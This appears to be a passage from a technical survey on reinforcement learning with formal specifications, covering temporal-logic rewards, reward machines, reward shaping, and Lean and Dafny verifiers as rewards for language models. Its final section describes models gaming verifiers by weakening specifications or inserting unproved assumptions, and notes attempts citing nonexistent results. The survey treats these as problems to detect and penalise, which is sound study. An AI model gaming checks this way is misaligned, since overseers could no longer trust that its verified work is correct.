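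But a high total reward does not ensure this, because a robot that rushes to the goal collects a large reward in the early steps, which can outweigh a brief departure after step 20. Saxena and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and cover only part of STL. In one experiment, a simulated mobile robot had to be in two circles at set times. It learned the task with the funnel but not when its reward was just the current score. In another, the robot had to stay within 1 metre of a point, and its run scored 0.938 out of 1, compared with 0.102 for an earlier method. The earlier method ignores margins, so it did not reward the robot for moving closer to the point.

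A successor, *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026), limits the robot's state instead of its score. It starts from a moving region, or tube, designed so that every run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a ball-shaped tube, the reward is proportional to the ball's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre. For a box-shaped tube, the reward adds up the margins in each dimension, so if the dimensions have equal weight, a robot that is 0.5 inside the box in one dimension and 0.1 outside it in another still gets a positive reward. The method covers all of STL, but another program must first construct the tube, which involves deciding where the robot should be and when.

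Funnels for "eventually" also need a target time, which Saxena and colleagues choose in advance. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) instead searches for suitable times automatically. If the robot must visit A and B within 160 steps, the algorithm might propose reaching A at step 35 and B at step 120. The policy receives these times as input and earns rewards for approaching and reaching each region on schedule. A neural network learns to predict how well each schedule will work, and the search concentrates on the promising ones. Across five simulated environments, the success rate was on average 31.6% higher than with the best competing method. TGPO does not yet handle formulas with "or" or "always eventually".

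### STL formulas as events in a reward machine

Reward machines are another form of memory, and two papers from 2026 combine them with STL. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) still write the machine by hand but let STL formulas trigger its transitions. A formula's score may be undecided partway through a run, so a monitoring program computes the lowest and highest values the score could still take. In the three-step example, the score for reaching the goal lies between −1 and 1 after the second step, because the robot has already achieved −1 and the best possible margin is 1. After the third step the lower limit is 0.4, so the formula is certain to hold and the machine can change state.

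The agent sees the machine's state and, if the designer wishes, the current scores of the formulas. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend that triggers be formulas that cover only a few steps, because the score of a long formula gives little information until the end of the episode. They use long formulas to evaluate the finished policy.

In their first experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door in grids from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 cells. They trained the same algorithm five times with the reward machine and five times with only the environment's own reward, which is close to 1 for a quick success and 0 for failure. On the largest grid, the average reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it. The average and spread without the machine are consistent with one successful training run out of five. On the 7 × 7 grid, both groups reached 0.97. We can learn little about STL from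 this experiment, because an ordinary reward machine could also detect that the agent has the key or has opened the door.

The second experiment makes more use of the logic. A cart had to move to region A on the left and then to region B on the right, while balancing a pole. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 while in B. Some agents learned to stay on the left and collect 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described this behaviour with the formula

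◇[100,200] □[0,300] (x < 0)

which holds if the cart, starting at some step between 100 and 200, spends 300 steps in a row on the left. They added a second machine that ends the episode when this happens. Without it, some of the ten training runs ended with a total reward of around 800, but with it all ten reached about 3,000. The formula repaired a flaw that the researchers had already seen in the trained agents. The rewards of 1, 2 and 10 were still their own choice, and nothing in the method ensures that maximising them maximises the probability of completing the task.

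### Compiling STL into a reward machine

Bozkurt and colleagues instead derive the whole machine from the formula, for all of STL. In their example formula, a robot must eventually reach a region and, from then on, return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. Each departure starts a new deadline, so a fixed number of clocks may not be enough. The machine therefore keeps a list of entries, each with its own clock, and adds one when a new deadline begins. Where the formula contains an "or", the agent may have to choose which option to pursue, much like the jump action in automata for infinite runs.

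The machine spreads a total weight of 1 over the entries, and the reward is proportional to the weight in accepting states. It accounts for margins by treating measurements as if they were noisy. In one example, the region extends from 3 to 5 and the robot is at 3.1, only 0.1 inside. The machine assigns probability 0.6 to the robot being inside and 0.4 to it being outside. Of that 0.4, 0.2 stays in the original entry, which tracks further departures, and 0.2 moves to a new entry with a clock at zero. The original entry now holds 0.8, and with a scale factor of 0.1 the reward is 0.08. At the centre of the region the robot would keep the full weight and earn 0.1, so the reward encourages it to stay well inside.

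Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Below 1, a higher return doesn't always mean a higher probability of satisfying the formula, because splitting the weight replaces the minimum with an average. Suppose a formula has two parts with equal weight. A policy that satisfies both parts in 60% of runs and neither in the rest has a return of roughly 0.6. A policy that always satisfies one part and satisfies the other in 30% of runs has a return of roughly 0.65, although it satisfies the whole formula only half as often. If no policy can reach a return of 1, the agent may therefore learn a policy that doesn't maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

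They tested the method in five simulated environments, from balancing a pole to controlling a robotic hand. In each, the agent had to move a position x above 3 and then below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target region. The competing agents used the same learning algorithm, received the robustness score as a reward at every step, and tracked the past with either a recurrent neural network or the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x as input.

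On the easier task, agents with the reward machine soon satisfied the formula in every test run, while the competing agents came close in only one environment, a simulated robot arm. On the harder task, the competing agents did much worse, while those with the machine still succeeded in all or nearly all runs. The competing agents differed from those with the machine in both memory and reward, so the experiment does not show which difference caused their worse results. Bozkurt and colleagues also tested a version of their machine that ignores margins and treats each inequality as true or false. Agents with this version satisfied the formulas about as often as those with the full version, but usually with lower robustness scores. In these tasks, using margins mainly led agents to stay farther from the limits.

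The list of clocks can grow without bound, so the experiments capped it at 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine discards any new deadline along with its share of the weight, and the agent permanently loses that part of the reward. A formula that starts many overlapping deadlines could therefore penalise an agent that meets all of them.

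## Learning when the specified reward is rare

A robustness score gives a near miss more credit than a complete failure, but a reward derived from an LTL formula or an automaton usually doesn't. *Do It for HER* (2026) notes that goals stated as logical formulas tend, by definition, to produce sparse rewards, so the agent is rarely rewarded.

### How rarely a random agent succeeds

Suppose the warehouse is one long, empty aisle with A in the middle, X 20 cells to the left and E 20 cells to the right. In each 200-step episode, an untrained robot moves left or right with equal probability at every step. It reaches X in about 16% of episodes and gets back to A in about 0.5%. It completes the errand in about 0.002%, or once in 50,000 episodes.

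The probability falls so quickly because a random walker takes as long to cover three legs of 20 cells as a single leg of 60, and after 200 random steps the robot is typically only about 14 cells (√200) from its start. On average, it would need about ten million steps to receive its first reward. Obstacles and side aisles would make success even rarer.

CRM helps here because it lets the agent learn about the last part of the task from each accidental visit to E. A later section describes how to combine it with hindsight replay. Another remedy is to reward the agent for progress, but this can change which behaviour is best.

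### Shaping rewards that cancel out

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows how extra rewards meant to encourage an agent can lead it away from its goal. In its example, a bicycle has to reach a goal, with a reward of −1 for each step, 100 for reaching the goal, and no discount. The designer then adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each forward-and-back loop gives 1, and riding in circles forever yields more total reward than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

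Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, shaping adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. These cancel over a loop, so the loop's total reward is −2, the same as without shaping.

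Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what happens over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)]

Every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except the first and the last. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions don't affect Φ(s₀), because the run starts in s₀ whatever the agent does. The other term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. Shaping then lowers every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the optimal policies stay optimal, and a policy whose return was 0.1 below the optimum is still 0.1 below it.

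If the run ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which choice looks best to the agent. In an example from Grześ, an agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes them worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the state with the lower reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to 0 for whichever state a run ends in fixes this. The potential must also be 0 when a time limit cuts the run off, even if the same state has a different potential when a run continues.

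In Q-learning with a table, an agent that receives the shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for s. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be each state's true value under the best policy, because the agent would then only have to compare immediate rewards. Nobody knows these values before training, but a rough estimate can still help. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and its potential depended on how many it had collected. The flags were part of the state, so this potential already measured progress through a sequence of subtasks.

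### A potential from the automaton

An automaton provides such a measure for any task it can describe. For the warehouse errand, let d be the number of transitions remaining from the current automaton state to "done", and let the potential be 1 − d/3. The potential is 0 for "X is next", 1/3 for "A is next" and 2/3 for "E is next". Both "done" and "failed" end the run, so their potential must be 0.

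The seven-move run from the section on reward machines, with γ = 0.9, now earns these rewards:

| Move | Automaton state after the move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X is next | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | X is next | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A is next | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | A is next | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 5 | E is next | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 6 | E is next | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
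| 7 | done | 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 |

The robot gets a positive reward at each of the three locations and loses a little at every step in between. The discounted sum of the last column is 0.53, the same as without shaping. If the robot hits an obstacle after visiting X, it loses 1/3, so it gains nothing overall by visiting X and then crashing.

In the empty aisle, the untrained robot now receives a positive reward in 16% of episodes instead of 0.002%. Once it has learned to reach X, it can learn the way back to A, and then the way to E. But within each leg of the trip, the potential is nearly the same in every cell, so if X were 100 cells away, the robot would still almost never find it. The designer can make the potential also depend on the distance to the next location, since the theorem allows any function of the product state.

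A program can also estimate how much reward is still available instead of counting transitions. It treats the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can trigger any transition in a single step. With γ = 0.9, the three stages are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these values as potentials, each move that completes a stage earns 0 and every other move earns between −0.1 and −0.08. In the early experiments with reward machines, shaping with the negatives of such values sped up Q-learning and CRM in grid worlds but did not help in worlds with continuous states. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also found only a marginal gain in learning speed on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms had a practical advantage there, because training was much less sensitive to their scale.

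The theorem's guarantee covers only shaping rewards built from potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee does not extend to reward machines in general. A designer who adds other bonuses to a machine's transitions is not covered.

Shaping also does not correct a reward that was wrong from the start. A baseline described in *RLAF* (2025) combines an automaton-based potential with a reward of −0.1 per step and +10 for satisfying the formula. The slow route from the section on reward machines, which always succeeds after 100 steps, is better under the formula than the fast one, which has 60 steps and a 90% success rate. But without a discount, the slow route has an expected return of 10 − 10 = 0, while the fast one has at least 9 − 6 = 3. The potential does not change this order.

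### Splitting the task into a graph

Shaping still leaves one agent to learn the whole task. The alternative is to learn a separate policy for each part and let a planner put them together. SPECTRL, a specification language from 2019, makes the parts easy to find because it has only four constructions:

- "achieve b" means that the run reaches a state where b holds;
- "φ ensuring b" means that the run satisfies φ and b holds at every step;
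- "φ₁; φ₂" means that the run satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂;
- "φ₁ or φ₂" means that it satisfies at least one of the two.

Here b is a basic fact about the state or a combination of such facts with "and" and "or". If "clear" means that the robot is not touching an obstacle, the warehouse errand is

(achieve atX; achieve atA; achieve atE) ensuring clear

The language has no way to say "again and again", so it suits tasks that end.

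SPECTRL's original learning method compiled the specification into a finite-state monitor with shaped rewards and trained a single policy. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with DiRL, which first turns the specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region of the environment, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next under the safety rules that apply there. "Achieve" creates a single edge, "ensuring" adds a rule to every edge, ";" connects the end of one graph to the start of another, and "or" merges two starting points. A run satisfies the specification exactly when it follows a path from the start to a final vertex. The number of vertices grows in proportion to the specification's length, whereas the size of an automaton for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the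 formula's length.

DiRL then looks for the path with the highest chance of success. It gives each edge the cost −log p, where p is the probability that the policy for that edge succeeds. Adding these costs along a path is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the cheapest path is the one with the largest product. DiRL finds it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, but the costs are unknown until the policies exist. It therefore alternates between planning and learning:

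1. Pick the cheapest vertex to reach among those not yet processed. If it is a final vertex, stop and return the policies along its path.
2. Run the policies that lead to this vertex and record the states in which the robot actually arrives.
3. For each edge that leaves the vertex, train a policy from those states, and estimate its success probability from sample runs.
4. Return to step 1 with the new costs.

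Step 2 matters because a policy trained with the robot starting in the middle of a room may fail if the previous policy always ends with the robot near the door. This order also lets DiRL avoid training policies for edges that the search never needs.

Jothimurugan and colleagues use a nine-room building to show why planning is needed. The robot starts at the bottom left. It must visit either the top left room or the bottom right room and then go to the top right room, without touching an obstacle on the left side. No direct path leads from the bottom right room to the top right one. Suppose that trained policies reach the bottom right room 95% of the time and the top left room 80% of the time, and that they get from the top left room to the top right one 90% of the time. A greedy learner that takes the easier first subtask goes to the bottom right and gets stuck. The automaton-based potential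 doesn't prevent this, since both rooms are one transition away from acceptance.

DiRL also tries the bottom right room first, because its cost is 0.05 against 0.22 for the top left. It trains a policy for the next leg, but the policy never succeeds, so DiRL gives that edge an infinite cost. It then trains the last leg from the top left room. The resulting path has a cost of 0.33 and succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

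Jothimurugan and colleagues tested five specifications in a larger building with 16 rooms, with ten training runs for each. The specifications' graphs had 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges. DiRL learned good policies for all five, and the number of steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. None of the competing methods learned good policies for graphs with more than four edges. These methods included the original SPECTRL, two methods for reward machines and one based on robustness scores.

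DiRL also did best with a simulated robot arm whose state consists of 25 numbers. The arm had to approach a block, grasp it, lift it and carry it to a target. The hardest version, in which the arm had to choose between two such sequences, took DiRL longer to learn.

DiRL assumes that the simulator can restart from any state the robot has visited, an advantage in these experiments that a physical robot would not offer. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest running the policies learned so far to get back to such a state, which would take extra steps. DiRL also commits to one path from each region, although the best next step may depend on where in the region the robot is. Like the options of a reward machine, the policy for each edge is learned without regard to what comes after that edge.

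### Policies that take the formula as input

If the warehouse manager changes the errand, all the methods described so far require retraining, or at least training the new parts. A policy that takes the formula as an additional input could carry out the new errand immediately. Researchers train such a policy on a different random formula in each episode, then test it on new formulas.

LTL2Action, from 2021, was an early method of this kind. After each step, it rewrites the formula to include only what the rest of the run must still satisfy, as in constructing the errand automaton. A graph neural network turns the remaining formula into a list of numbers for the policy. This approach is weak on longer formulas because they are unlike any input the network has processed before.

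Later methods give the policy a more regular input. RAD-embeddings (2024) trains a network to represent automata, then gives the policy that representation. DeepLTL (2025) gives it a sequence of subgoals, each specifying what to reach and what to avoid. GCRL-LTL (2023) searches the automaton for a promising sequence of subgoals. GenZ-LTL (2025) gives the policy only the current subgoal. The warehouse robot's first subgoal is "reach X, avoid obstacles", whether two or twenty locations follow. A longer formula therefore gives the policy no unfamiliar inputs, as long as its individual subgoals resemble those from training.

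### Where generalisation fails

*SpecRLBench*, from April 2026, compares these five methods in 19 variants of three environments. In the first, an agent moves on a grid with 12 letters, each appearing twice. In the second, a robot drives or walks among coloured zones. In the third, a robot arm with seven joints moves among coloured regions in space. The positions of the letters or zones change between episodes. The researchers trained every method for 15 million steps with the same network sizes, repeated each training run five times, and tested each policy on 100 runs.

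These are the success rates on five formulas like those in training and five longer ones that the agents had not seen:

| Method | Letters: familiar / unseen | Zones: familiar / unseen | Arm: familiar / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% / 1% | 58% / 4% | 37% / 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% / 66% | 85% / 63% | 90% / 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% / 79% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% / 70% | 84% / 71% | 98% / 95% |
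| GenZ-LTL | 98% / 94% | 98% / 96% | 100% / 100% |

LTL2Action almost never succeeded on the unseen formulas. GenZ-LTL did nearly as well on them as on the formulas used in training, which fits the idea that familiar subgoals matter more than a familiar formula. It also needed the fewest steps on the unseen letter formulas, averaging 13.1 in its successful runs against 14.3 for DeepLTL. This is somewhat surprising, because its policy sees only the current subgoal and so can't choose the copy of a letter that is closer to the next letter. All the methods took longer than the shortest possible routes.

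The four researchers who built the benchmark also developed GenZ-LTL. Its lead is so large that their choice of tests is unlikely to explain all of it, but a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

Most methods struggled to stay safe on tasks that never end. When the agents had to keep visiting several letters while avoiding others, GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. The first two use a threshold to decide whether an action is safe enough, and the right threshold varies between formulas. GenZ-LTL instead treats safety as a constraint during training, but its success rate also fell as the sequences got longer and the number of letters to avoid grew.

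Harder environments reduced success even on familiar formulas. The methods did worse with a four-legged robot than with a simple one, with camera images than with distance sensors, and with moving zones than with fixed ones. The researchers also tested policies trained for one robot in environments with several robots. GenZ-LTL completed 69% of tasks that required all robots to be in the same kind of zone at once, compared with 51% for DeepLTL and 44% for GCRL-LTL. The robots could not communicate, though some joint tasks require it.

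None of these tests introduced a new atomic proposition. A policy trained on four colours may cope with a new order of visits, but the tests did not measure how it would handle a fifth colour.

### Learning a measure of progress without an automaton

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, November 2026) describes a method that requires no automaton, only a program that checks whether a run has satisfied the specification. One neural network, the predictor, takes the run so far as input and estimates the probability that the current policy will satisfy the specification later in the run. The policy, called the actor, receives the current state and the output of the predictor's second-to-last layer.

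Training alternates between the actor and the predictor. The actor produces a batch of runs, and the program labels points in each run by whether the agent later succeeded. The actor learns to repeat actions from the better runs, whose weights grow exponentially with reward so that rare successes count heavily. The predictor then learns from the labels.

The idea is that predicting success well requires the same memory as the automaton. The network has to distinguish a warehouse robot that is back at A after visiting X from one that has just started there, and the actor can then use this distinction to decide where to go.

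Brozovich and colleagues prove that the predictor's output identifies the automaton state if two conditions hold. The predictions must be within some ε of the true probabilities, and in any given environment state, the success probabilities of two different automaton states must be more than 4ε apart. The second condition can fail. Suppose a robot must take parcels from X to E and parcels from Y to F, and both trips are equally easy. Halfway along, the robot has the same chance of success with either parcel but must drive in different directions. The condition also fails at the start of training if the agent never succeeds, because every probability is then 0.

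In tests, the predictor learned to track the automaton. A linear classifier could recover the automaton state from the predictor's internal state with over 99% accuracy on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and 94% accuracy on a counting task in a grid world.

In the harder of the two robot tasks, the robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a third whenever it had touched a fourth, and avoid both a fifth landmark and another robot. Actor-Predictor reached an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER, which shapes rewards by progress through the automaton, and 0.057 for Voloshin and colleagues' method, which uses eventual discounting. Actor-Predictor's lead over CyclER is smaller than the variation between CyclER's five training runs. Actor-Predictor converged the most slowly of the three because it had neither the automaton state nor any reward shaping.

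In the counting task, the agent had to complete one subtask n times and then another subtask exactly n times, for the largest n it could. No finite automaton can check this for unlimited n. Actor-Predictor learned to reach n = 9 in four of five training runs and stopped at 1 in the fifth. CyclER reached 2 with a 137-state automaton that could count up to 15. The automaton's limit can't explain CyclER's result, because no method got near 15.

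The predictor alone doesn't explain it either. Without the exponential weights, Actor-Predictor also stopped at n = 1, as did GRPO, the same kind of training algorithm without a predictor. Brozovich and colleagues do not report testing GRPO with the exponential weights, so it is unclear how much the predictor contributed.

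## Proof checkers and program verifiers as rewards

Besides specifying how an agent should behave in an environment, formal methods can provide rewards for a language model that writes mathematical proofs, or programs together with proofs that they work. A mechanical checker gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem or the program's specification already defines success, so nobody has to design a separate reward function for each task.

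### One training step

For mathematics, most researchers use the proof assistant Lean, in which the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof as a sequence of small steps called tactics. Lean executes the tactics in order and tracks the goals still to be proved. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

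Suppose the statement is that 1 + 2 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2 for every natural number n. A training step might go like this:

1. The model receives the statement with the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should be.
2. It writes eight attempts. One of them begins with induction, which replaces the goal with two smaller ones: the case n = 0, and the step from n to n + 1. It then tries to prove each by algebra.
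3. Lean checks all eight. The training program must also reject any attempt that still contains "sorry", because this word closes a goal without proving it.
4. Each accepted attempt earns 1 and each rejected attempt earns 0.
5. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less so.

GRPO, a common rule for the last step, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 before rescaling. If all eight fail, every difference is 0, and the model learns nothing from this statement.

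Rewards from proof checkers and program verifiers avoid several difficulties of temporal-logic rewards. The state is the text so far, and each action adds to it deterministically. There is no labelling function that could mislabel sensor readings. The task ends, which avoids the problems of infinite runs. But the reward is just as sparse, since a long proof with one false step gets the same 0 as nonsense. The checker also verifies only the text. Lean could confirm that a warehouse robot's program avoids all obstacles in a mathematical model of the warehouse, but not that the robot's real wheels move as they do in the model.

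### AlphaProof

AlphaProof was an early success of this approach. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people had written too few Lean proofs to train a strong model on, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the problems ranged from middle-school exercises to olympiad problems.

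A second model then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement using AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm earlier used for chess and Go. The model trained on every proof that Lean accepted and could then solve harder problems. Mistranslated problems did little harm because they were still definite mathematical statements, and the model could learn from proving or disproving them.

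In a competition, however, a proof of the wrong statement is worthless, so people translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) into formal language by hand. During the contest, AlphaProof continued to train on variations of each problem that it generated itself. Training on variations also helps with sparse rewards, because the system may prove some easier variations even when it cannot yet prove the original.

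AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

### The strongest provers of 2026

*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares recent systems on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a North American university contest. Among provers from 2025, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 12.8% of the problems and Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 86.5%. In 2026, HOA, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proved all 672 and all six problems from that year's IMO. EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5, proved 99.6% of the PutnamBench problems and all six from the IMO. The EUREKA system, a public service that runs an open-weight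 DeepSeek model, proved 670 of the PutnamBench problems, at an average price of $0.17 each, and five of the six from the IMO.

Ganguly and colleagues' model writes Lean code, reads the error messages and tries again, so Lean guides the search without further training of the model. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained provers to such simple loops. Their most capable agent, which could call on AlphaProof, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. A basic agent that only alternated between a general language model and Lean later solved the same nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. They tested the basic agent only on those nine, so the comparison does not show how it would have done on the other 344.

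The scale of such proofs has also changed. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about sphere packing took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean.

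### Rewards for verified programs

Researchers who train models to write code usually reward programs that pass a set of tests. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. A program verifier instead checks whether the program meets its specification on every possible input.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of a Dafny program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. Its specification has one postcondition, which requires the result s to equal n(n + 1)/2 when the program finishes. The program starts with i = 0 and s = 0, then repeatedly raises i by 1 and adds i to s until i reaches n.

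To verify the loop, Dafny needs an invariant, a fact that is true before and after every round. Here it is s = i(i + 1)/2. Dafny must establish three things:

- The invariant is true at the start, since both sides are 0.
- Each round preserves it, since i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.
- At the end i equals n, which gives the postcondition.

The conditions that must be proved are called proof obligations, and an automatic solver handles the algebra. The model mostly has to write the code and find the right invariants.

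Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained language models to do this. In each episode, the model has up to 20 turns to write a program, run the verifier, read its error messages and revise. On the benchmark DafnyBench, the model receives only the specification and must write both the code and the proof. These are the success rates on tasks held out from training:

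| Training | Verified programs |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for full success only | 71.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 93.5% |

The final result came partly from a second model, which was trained only to write proofs for finished programs and could replace the first model's invariants with its own. Without it, the method reached 88.7%. The trained models also improved on Rust programs checked by the verifier Verus, although neither Rust nor Verus had appeared in training.

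Another benchmark, SWE-Proof, uses bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. For each one, the model must write a small verified program that captures the behaviour the fix should have. Training raised the success rate from 56.3% to 100%. When the model also had to write the fix for the project, the share of fixes that passed the project's tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The proof covers only the small program, so a fix to the real project can still be wrong.

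### Partial credit

The gap between 71.0% and 93.5% comes from the reward alone, because Ma and colleagues kept everything else the same. Their reward uses the verifier's error messages, which list the obligations that remain unproved. The program sorts the obligations into categories c, such as postconditions and safety (for example, never reading past the end of an array). If r_c is the share proved in a category and w_c its weight, the partial score is

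Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

Suppose a task has three postconditions, with a combined weight of 1, and two safety obligations, with a combined weight of 0.5. A program that fails only one postcondition scores (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.78. The number of obligations is fixed before the episode starts so that the model can't earn credit by adding and proving trivial invariants, such as "true".

A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, so it always scores higher than a partial one. The reward is still not an optimality-preserving translation, because a policy that never finishes a proof but always scores 0.9 has a higher average than one that earns the full 3 in a quarter of its attempts and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.75. In the experiments, the benefit to learning seems to have outweighed this risk.

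When the model only has to add the proof to a correct program, Ma and colleagues also give credit for intermediate facts. They take these facts from a reference proof that the model never sees, insert each one into the model's program, and use the verifier to check whether the model's own invariants are enough to prove it.

Unfinished mathematical proofs are harder to score. In the system of Tsoukalas and colleagues, a cheaper language model compares unfinished proofs and ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The ranking decides which ones the agent develops further, so it serves as partial credit during the search, not as a training reward. On problems the agent failed to solve, some of the highest-ranked attempts had only restated the theorem as an unproved lemma, and others relied on "known results" that did not exist. Lean never accepted any of these attempts as finished proofs.

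### Proofs of the wrong statement

When Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not be the intended one. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This statement is false in Lean because the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

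This mistake is fairly harmless, because no correct proof exists and the model can never earn the reward of 1. A statement that is too weak is worse, because the model can earn full reward for a proof with no content. For instance, if a theorem assumes that some natural number is less than 0, anything follows from that assumption.

Few people have measured how common such mismatches are. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. For about 38 of these (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. As Xena points out, OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and some of the code covers only intermediate results. The figure is therefore a better measure of how often the presence of Lean code could mislead a reader than of how often translation fails.

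Benchmarks contain errors too. Ganguly and colleagues refuted 9 of the 600 statements in one program-verification benchmark (1.5%) and 1 of 189 in another (0.5%), which lacked a necessary precondition. These rates count only false statements. They miss statements that are accidentally too easy, which can be proved and would therefore be counted as successes.

A strong prover can help find mistakes in problem statements. The agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues proved two Erdős problems under one reading of the word "density". This showed that the original wording was ambiguous and needed a different reading, and the agent then solved the corrected versions. For conjectures about number sequences that a language model had translated into formal statements, the researchers made the agent first prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms. This check catches many wrong definitions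 but not errors in the conjecture itself, so people still reviewed the results.

Human review is easy when a statement uses only familiar definitions. For example, Mathlib, Lean's main library, already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had carefully vetted. By contrast, a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions.

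The written proof may also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It also shows that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. Such a difference matters to someone who uses Lean to check a paper's argument, but it matters less for a training reward, because any valid proof of the right statement should receive a reward of 1.

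### Changing the question or fooling the checker

A model that learns from a verifier can also earn reward by changing what the verifier checks. It might weaken a postcondition until it is trivial, add a precondition that excludes difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma and colleagues cite work in which language models that wrote both specifications and code produced such weakened specifications.

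Their own training program compares the submitted specification with the original and checks for unproved assumptions. It deducts 1 point for a changed specification and 3 for an assumption, and withholds the bonus in either case. A partial proof with neither violation scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes only because its specification was changed scores at most 0, and one that relies on a forbidden assumption scores at most −2, which is lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

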